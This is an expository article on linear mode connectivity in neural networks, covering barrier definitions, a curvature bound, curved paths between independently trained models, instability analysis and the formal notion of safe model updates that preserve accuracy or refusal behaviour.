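# Linear mode connectivity: low-loss paths between trained neural networks and their use in finding safe updates

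## Trained networks as points in weight space, and how a barrier is measured

Two trained neural networks of the same design have linear mode connectivity when every network on the straight line between them, in the space of all possible weights, performs about as well as the two at the ends. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used this property to ask whether chance events in training, such as the order of the examples, change where training ends up. Researchers have since used it to merge models and to change a trained model without damaging what it already does well.

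### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights, which are arranged in a matrix for each layer. Each layer multiplies its input by its matrix and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. If all the weights are written in one long list, θ, the network is a single point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. ResNet-20, a small image classifier used in many of these experiments, has about 274,000 weights in the version that Frankle and colleagues trained, and large language models have billions. Distance in weight space is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

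The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network θ does on a set of examples. Classifiers and language models mostly use cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the right answer. An example with a p of 0.9 adds a term of about 0.11 to that average, and one with a p of 0.5 adds about 0.69. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves all the weights a small step downhill. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so two runs that start from the same weights follow different paths if their examples are shuffled differently. A point where training has reached low loss is called a mode.

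Fine-tuning takes a trained network and trains it further on new data. The fine-tuned weights minus the original ones form the task vector, which points from the old model to the new one in weight space. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant of fine-tuning that freezes each original matrix W and trains only an addition BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that leaves 131,072 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. The result, W + BA, is still a point in the full weight space. Mixing two LoRA models requires mixing the products BA, because mixing the Bs and the As separately gives a different network.

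### What counts as a safe update

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a safe update. An update adds a vector u to the weights θ, giving θ′ = θ + u. Someone chooses a behaviour to protect, a score φ for it (lower is better) and a tolerance δ. An update method is safe if the average score of θ′ on the relevant inputs never exceeds δ, whatever new data the method receives. It follows that the original model must already meet the tolerance. The definition leaves out performance on the new task, so a method that changes nothing passes whenever the original model does. A useful safe update must therefore also achieve what its maker wanted.

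The protected behaviour can be accuracy on an old task. If φ is one minus accuracy and δ is 0.10, the updated model must still get at least 90% right. Researchers call a loss of accuracy on old tasks catastrophic forgetting. The protected behaviour can also be refusal of harmful requests, with φ equal to 1 when a language model complies and 0 when it refuses. A δ of 0.02 then allows the model to comply with at most 2% of harmful requests. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues motivate their work with both problems, though the φ in their experiments is one minus accuracy on a task. Protecting one behaviour does not guarantee the other, since a fine-tuned chat model could answer every old exam question correctly but no longer refuse any request.

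### Three baselines for a barrier

Interpolation mixes two networks weight by weight:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α between 0 and 1.

The interpolated network is the first network at α = 0, the second at α = 1, and the average of their weights at α = 0.5. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good networks can be useless. The loss barrier measures how much the loss rises along the path between them. If the barrier is close to zero on the straight line, the two networks are linearly mode connected. If the loss stays low only along a curved path, they have the weaker property of mode connectivity.

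The trouble is that "how much worse" needs a baseline, and three are in use:

- **Straight-line mix of the end losses:** the maximum over α of L(θ(α)) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)].
- **Average of the end losses:** the maximum of L(θ(α)), minus ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)].
- **Worse end:** the maximum of L(θ(α)), minus the larger of L(θ₁) and L(θ₂).

*Manifold Metric* (2024) subtracts the straight-line mix, which it takes from Entezari and colleagues, and *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) does the same. Subtracting the average goes back to Frankle and colleagues, who applied it to the error rate, and is still common in work on large models, such as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026). *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) subtracts the value at the worse end.

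Suppose the two ends have losses of 0.20 and 0.40, and the loss peaks at 0.45 at the midpoint. The straight-line mix of the end losses there is 0.30, the same as their average, so measuring from either gives a barrier of 0.15. Measuring from the worse end gives 0.05. If the peak moves away from the midpoint, the mix at the peak no longer equals the average. The table keeps the same two ends and assumes that the rise above the mix is greatest at the peak.

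| Shape of the line | Above the mix | Above the average | Above the worse end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of 0.45 at α = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Peak of 0.45 at α = 0.25, nearer the better network | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Peak of 0.45 at α = 0.75, nearer the worse network | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Even slope from 0.20 to 0.40, no bump | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The line in the last row has no bump, but its barrier measured against the average is 0.10 because one end has a higher loss than the other. This also happens with real models. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a line between two LoRA-tuned reasoning models on which the loss climbs steadily from 2.06 to 4.93, and treats the two as sharing one basin. The average formula would give that line a barrier of about 1.4. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, avoids this problem by stating the average formula only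 for ends of roughly equal loss. Kwok and colleagues, whose end losses were nearly identical, found the straight-line mix and the average interchangeable. An original model and its fine-tuned version seldom have equal losses on the old task, so the choice of baseline matters for updates. Unless another baseline is stated, "barrier" means the rise above the straight-line mix.

For safety, though, measuring the barrier from the worse end has an advantage. A tolerance is an absolute limit on loss, and a line can have zero barrier above the mix of the two end losses and still exceed that limit. If the loss rises evenly from 0.20 to 0.40, for example, three quarters of the line is above a limit of 0.25. If both ends meet the limit and the loss never rises above the worse end, every point between them meets it too.

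### Sampling the line, and choosing what to measure

Researchers usually estimate the barrier by testing equally spaced values of α and taking the worst result. Frankle and colleagues used 30 values, and Kwok and colleagues used 11. Apart from evaluation noise, this method can underestimate the barrier but not overestimate it. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) tested 25 values between pairs of wide ResNet-20 networks after matching their neurons. They found that test accuracy rises slightly near each end before it falls toward the middle. The average gain over the nearer network was 0.18 percentage points at α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, which a test of only the ends and the midpoint would have missed.

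There is no agreed threshold for "close to zero" either. Frankle and colleagues counted two networks as connected if the error rate rose by less than 2 percentage points. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) calls a barrier below 0.35 "moderate" for LoRA models, but it measures the barrier in loss rather than error rate. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) adds that an absolute barrier ignores how hard the task is. A drop of 10 percentage points in accuracy is modest for a network that scores 95%, but it halves the accuracy of one that scores 20%.

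A barrier can be measured in training loss or test loss, and the results can differ because a network fits its training examples more closely than new ones. Frankle and colleagues found that the two agreed for small networks but not for Inception-v3, a large image classifier. Copies of Inception-v3 that split 16% of the way through training or later were connected by test error, but copies were not connected by training error at any split point examined. Kwok and colleagues also found slightly smaller barriers in test error than in training loss, which they explain by the training loss being almost zero at the endpoints and so having more room to rise.

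Loss and accuracy can diverge even more. Accuracy counts only whether the top answer is right, while cross-entropy also depends on how confident the network was. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained pairs of small networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For one design, the test-loss barrier was zero, but the mixed networks lost about 16% in accuracy. They attribute this to overfitting. An overfitted network makes confident mistakes, which greatly increase cross-entropy. A mixed network that is wrong more often but less confident can therefore have a lower loss, though this last step is a plausible reading of their result that they did not test separately. In a related run, with networks that started from different random weights, the test loss was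 flat in the middle of the line, while on the training data there was a clear barrier and accuracy fell by about 80%.

In language models, the loss may also fail to reflect the behaviour of interest. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* scores each mix of reasoning models by its loss on the final answer alone, placed straight after a maths question. One of the tuned models writes far longer solutions than the others, so it gives a low probability to an answer without working, however well it solves the problem when allowed to write it out. A high loss on that line is therefore partly a matter of style. Similarly, a flat line in ordinary text loss is no evidence that the models along it still refuse harmful requests, so researchers have to measure refusal directly.

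### Distance, curvature and a ceiling on the barrier

Curvature is how fast the slope of the loss changes along a given direction. The loss curves upward like a bowl where curvature is positive, and downward like the top of a hill where it is negative. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction at a point.

A barrier is a place where the loss bends over, so a limit on that bending is also a limit on the barrier. Let D be the distance between the two networks and g(α) the loss at θ(α). As α goes from 0 to 1 the network travels a distance D, which makes the second derivative g″(α) equal to D² times the curvature along the line. Suppose that curvature is never below −κ. Then g″(α) ≥ −κD² everywhere. Add the parabola ½κD²α² to g. Its second derivative is κD², just enough to cancel the worst bending, so the sum is convex (it never bends over)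 and lies on or below the straight line between its ends:

g(α) + ½κD²α² ≤ (1 − α)g(0) + α[g(1) + ½κD²]

Rearranged, this is

g(α) − [(1 − α)g(0) + αg(1)] ≤ ½κD²α(1 − α).

The left side is the rise above the straight-line mix. On the right, α(1 − α) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals ¼, so the barrier is at most κD²/8. With D = 2 and κ = 0.1, this bound is 0.1 × 4 / 8 = 0.05. Halving D reduces the bound to a quarter of that, 0.0125.

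*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) includes a toy loss that is useful for checking the ceiling on the barrier. The loss is (θ − 1)²(θ + 1)², where θ is a single weight, and its minima are at −1 and 1. Its curvature, 12θ² − 4, is lowest at θ = 0, where it equals −4, so κ = 4. The minima are 2 apart, so the ceiling is 2, and the actual barrier is 1.

Song and Zheng state a similar bound for the midpoint, but they limit the curvature in all directions and assume that both networks sit where the loss is nearly flat. The derivation above needs only a limit on downward bending along the line between the networks. Singh and colleagues give an estimate, which is not an upper bound. It also grows with the squared distance, but it uses the curvature at the two ends, which is positive. This is compatible with the bound above because a loss that climbs away from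 both ends must bend downward somewhere between them. Their estimates were in the right range for trained ResNet-20 networks, but on the toy loss the formula gives 4, which is four times the true value.

The ceiling is not much use for real networks that are far apart. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of ResNet-50 networks that ended about 38 to 41 apart, with training-loss barriers that round to 0.00. At a distance of 40, κ = 0.1 gives a ceiling of 20, while blind guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. To guarantee a barrier of at most 0.05 at that distance, κ could be no more than 0.00025. κ is also hard to know, because it has to hold at every point on the line, including those that nobody tested. A flat loss along the line does not establish κ either. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports low-loss lines, between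 copies that split late in training, on which the curvature varied by a larger factor than the loss did.

The ceiling is tighter over short distances, so it can also limit the error from sampling the path. Neighbouring test points on an 11-point grid are D/10 apart, so a peak hidden between them can add at most a hundredth of the full ceiling to the measured barrier. In the example with D = 2 and κ = 0.1, that is 0.0005.

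If κ is zero, the ceiling is zero, because the loss is convex along the line and cannot rise above the mix. Where the loss is convex over a whole region, no two networks in the region have a barrier between them. The absence of a barrier does not prove that the loss is convex along the line. Singh and colleagues suggest inferring convexity from a negative barrier, but the rise above the mix is zero at both ends by construction, so its maximum cannot be negative, and a curve that stays below the mix can still be wavy. For example, take a loss that starts at 0.40, dips to 0.20, rises to 0.30 in the middle, dips to 0.20 again and ends at 0.40. All three formulas give zero for the whole line, yet the networks at the two dips have a barrier of 0.10 between them. Hepburn and colleagues found curves of this kind, with a drop in accuracy at the bump, and measured the bump from the dips instead of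 from the ends. Kwok and colleagues call the absence of a barrier necessary for local convexity and note that the converse takes extra assumptions. Even a line that is convex all the way covers only one direction out of hundreds of thousands, so tests of convexity compare many solutions at once.

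## Curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks

If two networks of the same design start from different random weights, the straight line between them after training usually crosses very high loss. Before 2018, researchers commonly pictured each solution at the bottom of its own valley. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, and Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, then found within weeks of each other that a curved path with almost no barrier can join such networks. Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, had already built low-loss chains of segments for a small digit classifier and a small language model, but their search struggled to hold even 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

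These studies all measured performance on the task that both networks learned, and none measured refusal of harmful requests.

### How to train a path

Garipov and colleagues keep the two trained networks, θ₁ and θ₂, fixed and add a third point w, the bend, which has as many weights as a whole network. One option is a quadratic Bézier curve:

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)w + t²θ₂, with t between 0 and 1.

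The curve sets out from θ₁ towards w and arrives at θ₂ from the direction of w, but it does not normally pass through w. The other option is a chain of two straight segments that meet at w:

γ(t) = (1 − 2t)θ₁ + 2tw for t up to ½, and (2 − 2t)w + (2t − 1)θ₂ after that.

The bend w can start at the midpoint of the straight line. Each training step draws a random t, computes the loss of the network γ(t) on a batch of examples and adjusts w to lower that loss. The gradient for w is the gradient at γ(t) times the coefficient of w. On the Bézier curve that coefficient is 0.5 at t = 0.5 and 0.18 at t = 0.1, so draws near the middle move the bend most. One pass over the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

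This procedure lowers the average loss along the path, so a narrow peak could remain. Garipov and colleagues therefore tested 121 equally spaced points on each finished path. The table gives the highest training loss and the highest test error they found. The loss includes a small penalty on large weights. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Image classifier and data | At the ends | Straight line | Bézier curve | Two segments |
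|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 / 7.0% | 2.57 / 90% | 0.040 / 7.0% | 0.045 / 7.3% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 / 5.7% | 2.61 / 80% | 0.022 / 6.2% | 0.047 / 7.4% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 / 4.6% | 2.20 / 67% | 0.038 / 4.8% | 0.037 / 10.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 / 29.9% | 4.94 / 99% | 0.141 / 31.2% | 0.200 / 30.9% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 / 24.4% | 5.53 / 99% | 0.098 / 26.1% | 0.109 / 26.1% |

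The worst VGG-16 network on the straight line has an error of 90% on ten classes, which is no better than random guessing. Networks on the curve perform almost as well as the two trained networks it connects. Along the Wide ResNet chain, training loss barely changes, but test error more than doubles at some point. Low training loss along a path therefore doesn't guarantee low test error.

Draxler and colleagues borrowed their method, AutoNEB, from chemistry, where it is used to trace how molecules rearrange. It places intermediate networks along the straight line between two trained networks and moves each one downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the path, so that none slides back towards an end. Where the loss between two neighbours is too high, the method inserts another network. A single run can get stuck on a bad path, so they trained ten networks of each design and replaced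 bad paths with detours through other networks. For example, if the path from A to B peaks at a loss of 0.05 and the one from B to C at 0.03, then A and C are connected by a path that peaks at 0.05.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the ends of the paths and 0.032 at their peaks, and test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. The paths were less flat on CIFAR-100, where the loss of ResNet-56 rose from 0.043 to 0.298, although test error rose only from 30.3% to 32.4%.

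### Why low-loss curves exist

Draxler and colleagues attribute the paths to spare capacity. Their example is a network with two hidden neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Swapping the neurons gives another point in weight space that computes the same function, but a gradual swap gets at least one input wrong along the way. A third neuron solves the problem. It first copies the second neuron and takes over its job. The second neuron, now idle, can turn into a copy of the first and take over from it. That frees the first to become what the second used to be, and the helper drops out. The output never changes. (The same freedom to reorder neurons accounts for many barriers on straight lines, which matching the neurons can lower.)

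Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, turned this manoeuvre into a theorem. They call a network ε-dropout stable if it can do without half the neurons in its last hidden layer, then in its last two, and so on down to the first, with the loss never more than ε above its original value. The remaining neurons may be rescaled to compensate. For two such networks A and B with one hidden layer each, the path runs as follows:

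1. Shift A's output weights onto the half of its neurons that can work alone. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it stays at or below A's loss plus ε.
2. The other half now has no influence. Overwrite its incoming weights with those of B's good half.
3. Shift the output weights from A's half to B's. Each network on this leg outputs a mix of what the two halves output, so its loss cannot exceed that of the worse half.
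4. Use the idle neurons to move B's neurons into their proper places, then reverse the first step to restore the whole of B.

Deeper networks need more segments, but the loss along the path still never exceeds that of the worse endpoint by more than ε. If A and B have losses of 0.20 and 0.25 and ε is 0.03, the loss along the path stays at or below 0.28. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) also proves that dropout stability implies a low-loss path in multilayer networks.

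Dropout stability can be tested, and it does not require training with dropout (randomly switching off neurons). Kuditipudi and colleagues found that small digit classifiers trained without dropout were fairly stable, judging by the best of 20 random choices of which neurons to keep. They also built a path of this general type between two VGG-11 networks trained with dropout on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed fairly low along the path, whereas on the straight line between them it reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%.

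Other theorems assume very wide networks instead. Freeman and Bruna's theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. According to Kuditipudi and colleagues, it guarantees a small loss along the path only if the number of neurons is exponential in the number of inputs. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves that, for deeper networks, the set of all weights with loss below any given level is connected, but the proof requires a hidden layer with more neurons than there are training examples. For CIFAR-10 that means more than 50,000 neurons in one layer, whereas the simplest classifiers that Draxler and colleagues tested had 256 in their fully connected hidden layer.

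Extra width alone does not guarantee a path between every pair of perfect solutions. For any width, Kuditipudi and colleagues construct a dataset that a network with two hidden neurons can fit exactly, yet a network of the chosen width has perfect solutions that no zero-loss path connects. An explanation of low-loss paths must therefore depend on some property of the solutions that training finds, and dropout stability is a reasonable candidate.

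### Newer searches and newer networks

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, doubt that the 2018 methods reliably join independent networks. The training script that Garipov and colleagues released uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights. When Tian and colleagues trained a pair of VGG-16 networks this way, the cosine similarity between corresponding layers ranged from 0.45 to 0.98. With different seeds, the similarity was close to zero, and the path found by the curve method had a peak training loss above 1.15.

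The script uses PyTorch, but Garipov and colleagues ran their curve experiments in TensorFlow and describe the endpoints as having different random initialisations. The script's default seed therefore does not show that the published endpoints were near-copies. The failed rerun is a better reason for doubt, though it involved only one pair.

Tian and colleagues also ran AutoNEB four times on ResNet-20 with its standard settings and got peaks between 0.52 and 1.65, far above the published 0.032. These runs seem to have joined single pairs without the detours. If so, they show that a single AutoNEB run is unreliable, as Draxler and colleagues had acknowledged, but they don't show that there is no low-loss path.

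Tian and colleagues' method, low-loss path finding, moves from one network to the other in thousands of small steps. Each step shifts some of the layers slightly towards the destination, rescales their weights, trains until the loss falls below a threshold, and rescales again. Rescaling matters because independently trained weight vectors are almost at right angles, so averaging two of equal length gives a vector only about 71% as long. Moving every layer at once worked for a very small network but failed for ResNet-18, so the method gradually includes more layers, roughly from input to output.

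The search connected at least ten pairs of networks for each of three designs on CIFAR-10, one of them a small image transformer, and training loss stayed below 0.1 on every path. The ResNet-18 paths peaked at about 0.04, and extra tuning brought one peak below 0.006. The search also joined networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. It is slow, taking 21 hours on an Nvidia H100 for one ResNet-18 path, against about 6.5 for AutoNEB on ResNet-20. Comparing the two methods' peaks is also not quite fair, because ResNet-18 has roughly forty times as many weights as ResNet-20 and so far more spare capacity. Test loss rose along the ResNet-18 paths even though training loss stayed low.

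The same group later applied the method to a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 97 (*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026). They report a path with loss below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%, with little variation over ten repeats. They conjecture that all weights with a loss that low form one connected region. The ten successes are consistent with this but cannot rule out isolated solutions that training rarely reaches.

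Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, adapted the search to a diffusion model that generates pictures of flowers and to NanoCLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They joined one pair of trained networks for each model. For NanoCLIP, training loss peaked at 0.09 on their path and at 6.69 on AutoNEB's. For the diffusion model, the training peaks were 0.03 and 0.17, but the test peaks were much closer, at 0.15 and 0.18. They also generated 1,000 images from each of 41 points on the diffusion path and scored them with a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Image quality was generally worse along the path than at its ends, while the training loss hardly changed.

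Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for language models in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*. They trained GPT-2-style models of about 30 and 50 million weights on five text collections, using two optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes). AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, while Muon evens out the update across each matrix. To connect two models, they first matched the models' neurons, then trained a path with one bend. Averaged over five random seeds, the barriers in validation loss fell from 0.26–0.45 on the straight line to 0.04–0.06 on the bent path for AdamW, and from 0.18–0.43 to 0.01–0.06 for Muon. The straight-line results also appear to include the matching step, so the improvement is due to the bend.

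The optimizer affects which solutions training reaches. If AdamW with weight decay λ converges, no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. Muon instead limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. For networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues prove that the perfect solutions within either limit form a connected set once the network is wide enough. For Muon, a width of four times the number of on-off patterns a neuron can produce across the training examples is sufficient, but this width is impractical for real data.

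A construction with only two hidden neurons places AdamW and Muon solutions in separate zero-loss regions, and any path between them must reach a squared-error loss of at least ½. The GPT-2-style models showed no such separation. On a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, the reported loss went from 3.51 to 3.48 and never exceeded 3.55, peaking about 0.06 above a linear interpolation between the endpoint losses. This barrier is about as low as those between models trained with the same optimizer. Along the path, the weight matrices changed steadily from having a few dominant directions, as under AdamW, to a more even spread across directions, as under Muon.

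### Why a curve is weak evidence that two networks are alike

A straight line is fixed by its two ends, but a curve has as many adjustable weights as a whole network, and they are trained on the same loss that is then reported for the curve. The midpoint of a two-segment chain, w, is a third trained network. The chain shows that some third network has low-loss lines to both ends, which is much weaker than showing a low-loss line between the ends themselves. The third network isn't unique either. Garipov and colleagues trained two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, and the bends ended 29.6 apart when the ends were 50 apart. This freedom makes the curve a poor test of similarity, but it is useful for building models with chosen properties, as in work that trains curves to unlearn data or repair tampered models.

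Finding a curved low-loss path between two networks also reveals little about that particular pair, because nearly every pair has one. In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) trained a VGG-16 network and six variants, each with one change: the batch size, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the weight decay, the scale of the initial weights or the use of altered copies of the images. Within a few epochs of curve training, they found a high-accuracy path from the original to each variant. Joining these paths at the original connects any two variants by a high-accuracy path with several bends.

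Some paths between networks are trivial if accuracy is the only measure. In a network with ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs) and no batch normalisation, all the weights can be shrunk towards zero, with the biases shrinking faster in later layers, so that the outputs all shrink by the same factor. The predicted class then stays the same. Garipov and colleagues point out that any two such networks are therefore connected by a path through zero on which accuracy never drops below that of the less accurate network, except at zero itself. However, the loss rises to 2.3 at zero for ten classes.

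Networks along a trained curve make different predictions even when the loss is flat. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a ResNet-164 curve with those of a second network further along. When the second network was at t = 0.4 or beyond, the averaged predictions had as few errors as those from averaging the two independently trained ends. Averaging helps only when networks make different mistakes, so a network less than halfway along the curve already differed usefully from the one at the start.

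Failure to find a low-loss curve is also weak evidence, because the search may have missed one. AutoNEB found a path between the two NanoCLIP models with a barrier of more than 6, although a path with a peak of 0.09 existed.

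## Straight low-loss paths between networks that share early training

According to Yao and colleagues, a straight low-loss path commonly joins two networks when they shared an early part of training, or when the neurons of one have been reordered to match the other. The finding about shared training is older and doesn't require changing either network. The experiments behind it measured loss or accuracy on the task being learned, not refusal of harmful requests.

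### Splitting one training run in two

Frankle and colleagues called their test instability analysis. It has four steps:

1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own random order of examples and its own random alterations of the images.
4. Measure the barrier in error rate on the line between the trained copies, above the average of their errors.

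The network counts as stable at step k if the barrier, averaged over nine repeats, is below 2 percentage points. At k = 0 the copies share only their starting weights. If k is the full length of training, the copies are identical and the barrier is zero, so the quantity of interest is the smallest k at which the network is stable.

Frankle and colleagues credit Nagarajan and Kolter with the one earlier example, a pair of small digit classifiers that started from the same weights and trained on separate sets of digits. They turned the observation into a general test and applied it to standard image classifiers. At k = 0, only LeNet, another small digit classifier, was stable. For every other network, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing, but all of these networks became stable later, as the table shows. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs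 in 1,000 classes.

| Network and data | Share of training before the barrier vanishes | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 0% | – | 1.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 55% | 24% |

Frankle and colleagues tested whether copies made later have lower barriers simply because they have less time to drift apart. They trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps, whatever the value of k, and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those measured without the extra training.

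Training was also far from over when the copies were made. The errors in the table were still far from their final values, and ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were still closer to their starting weights than to their final ones. The low-loss line between the trained copies was also long. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, it was more than half the distance that a network covers in the whole of training, and for ResNet-50 it was about a quarter.

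For the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, the number of images that two copies classified differently hardly depended on k, so the copies' predictions did not become more alike when the barrier vanished.

### The link to sparse subnetworks

Frankle and colleagues used the test to study a puzzle about pruning. Frankle and Carbin's 2019 lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone. To find one, researchers train the full network, delete its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train again. This worked for LeNet, but with the standard training settings, subnetworks of the four larger networks ended 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full networks.

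The subnetworks that were less accurate than the full network also failed the instability test. Resetting the weights to their values from slightly later in training fixed both problems, starting from about the same training step. For ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights left, that was step 500, less than 1% of the way through training. ResNet-50 subnetworks became stable 5.5% of the way through, much sooner than the full network.

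Stability does not guarantee full accuracy, though. Randomly pruned LeNet subnetworks had almost no barrier but were 1.6 points less accurate than the full network. The timing also matched only within a range of sparsity, which for ResNet-20 was 51.2% to 13.4% of weights remaining. Stability is a useful sign that a very sparse network will train well, but the evidence is a correlation.

### A single changed weight

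Instability analysis cannot show how small a disturbance is enough to separate two copies of a network, because different data orders keep pushing them apart until training ends. Kwok and colleagues removed all the later randomness by training both copies on the same examples, in the same order and with the same alterations, on hardware set to give repeatable results. The only difference is a single disturbance to one copy's weights at step t. Without it, the two trained networks are identical.

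Push sizes are relative to the size of the network's random starting weights, so 0.01 means about 1% of that size. Some pushes followed the gradient on another batch of examples, as if one copy had taken an extra training step. Others were random noise in all directions.

Changing a ResNet-20's weights by 0.01% at the start of training on CIFAR-10 was enough to produce a large barrier at the end. Kwok and colleagues then changed fewer and fewer weights, and changing just one still produced a barrier. That single-weight change is well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. Two runs with the same starting weights and data order could therefore end in different basins of training loss just because the hardware does not repeat its arithmetic exactly.

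This sensitivity fades quickly. The same pushes left much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point only a push of 10% left any barrier. Stability therefore keeps increasing long after a network passes the older test.

At the start of training, random noise and a push along a gradient both led to high barriers, which suggests that the network's state matters more than the direction of the push. Later, the direction did matter, with random noise less disruptive than a push along a gradient. Kwok and colleagues also repeated the experiment with different data orders and found barriers at least as high as those from a single push of the same size. Reordering neurons did not lower the barriers from the pushes.

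In *The Butterfly Effect*, neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, as a small gap does in a simple chaotic system. The title's comparison to chaos therefore holds only in part.

### Width, warm-up and the optimizer

Some training recipes make a network less sensitive. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* started with networks simple enough to be connected from k = 0 and added complications one at a time. The table compares its findings with those of Kwok and colleagues. Warm-up means raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and SGD is ordinary gradient descent on random batches.

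| Change | Kwok and colleagues | *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* |
|---|---|---|
| Wider and shallower network | Lower barriers, the largest single improvement | Lower barriers with fewer layers (width not varied) |
| Longer warm-up | Lower barriers | Lower barriers |
| Adam instead of SGD | Higher barriers | Higher barriers |
| Larger batches | Contradictory | No significant effect |
| Weight decay | Contradictory | No significant effect |

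Kwok and colleagues report in their main text that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but in their appendix they report the opposite for both. Their large-batch run also took 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, so batch size was not the only thing that changed. These results are not a good basis for choosing a batch size or weight decay to keep networks connected.

The evidence on Adam and warm-up is much better. In *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity*, a digit classifier with one hidden layer had a test-error barrier of 0.05 percentage points with SGD at a high learning rate. With Adam at a high learning rate, the barrier was 2.86 points. Warm-up over the first 5% of training cut it to 0.23, and lowering the learning rate instead cut it to 0.06. Similarly, Frankle and colleagues' sparse ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks were stable from the start only with warm-up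 or a lower learning rate.

Barriers can occur even between linear networks, which can compute only linear functions. A stack of eight linear layers had a barrier of about 74 points when trained with Adam, but only 0.06 when trained with SGD at a moderate learning rate. Adding nonlinear functions between the layers raised barriers further in deep networks, and so did using harder datasets.

*Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* also singles out weight sharing, the use of the same weights at every position in an image. A layer in which each neuron took input from only a small patch of the image stayed well connected as long as each patch had its own weights. A convolutional layer, which shares weights across patches, was less well connected.

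Kwok and colleagues found that combining the wide, shallow design with a warm-up ten times longer than usual made training more stable than either change alone, but perturbing the network at the very start of training still produced loss barriers. Sharing at least a little training is still a more dependable way to get a straight low-loss path.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Fine-tuning is more stable than training from scratch for ordinary image classifiers, as one would expect, because it starts from weights that are far from random. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned them on the other dataset and applied pushes during fine-tuning. After full pretraining, pushes of up to 1% left barriers of at most 0.01 in training loss, even between networks that ended about 70 apart. When they fine-tuned from a checkpoint only 0.24% of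 the way through pretraining, the barriers looked more like those of training from scratch.

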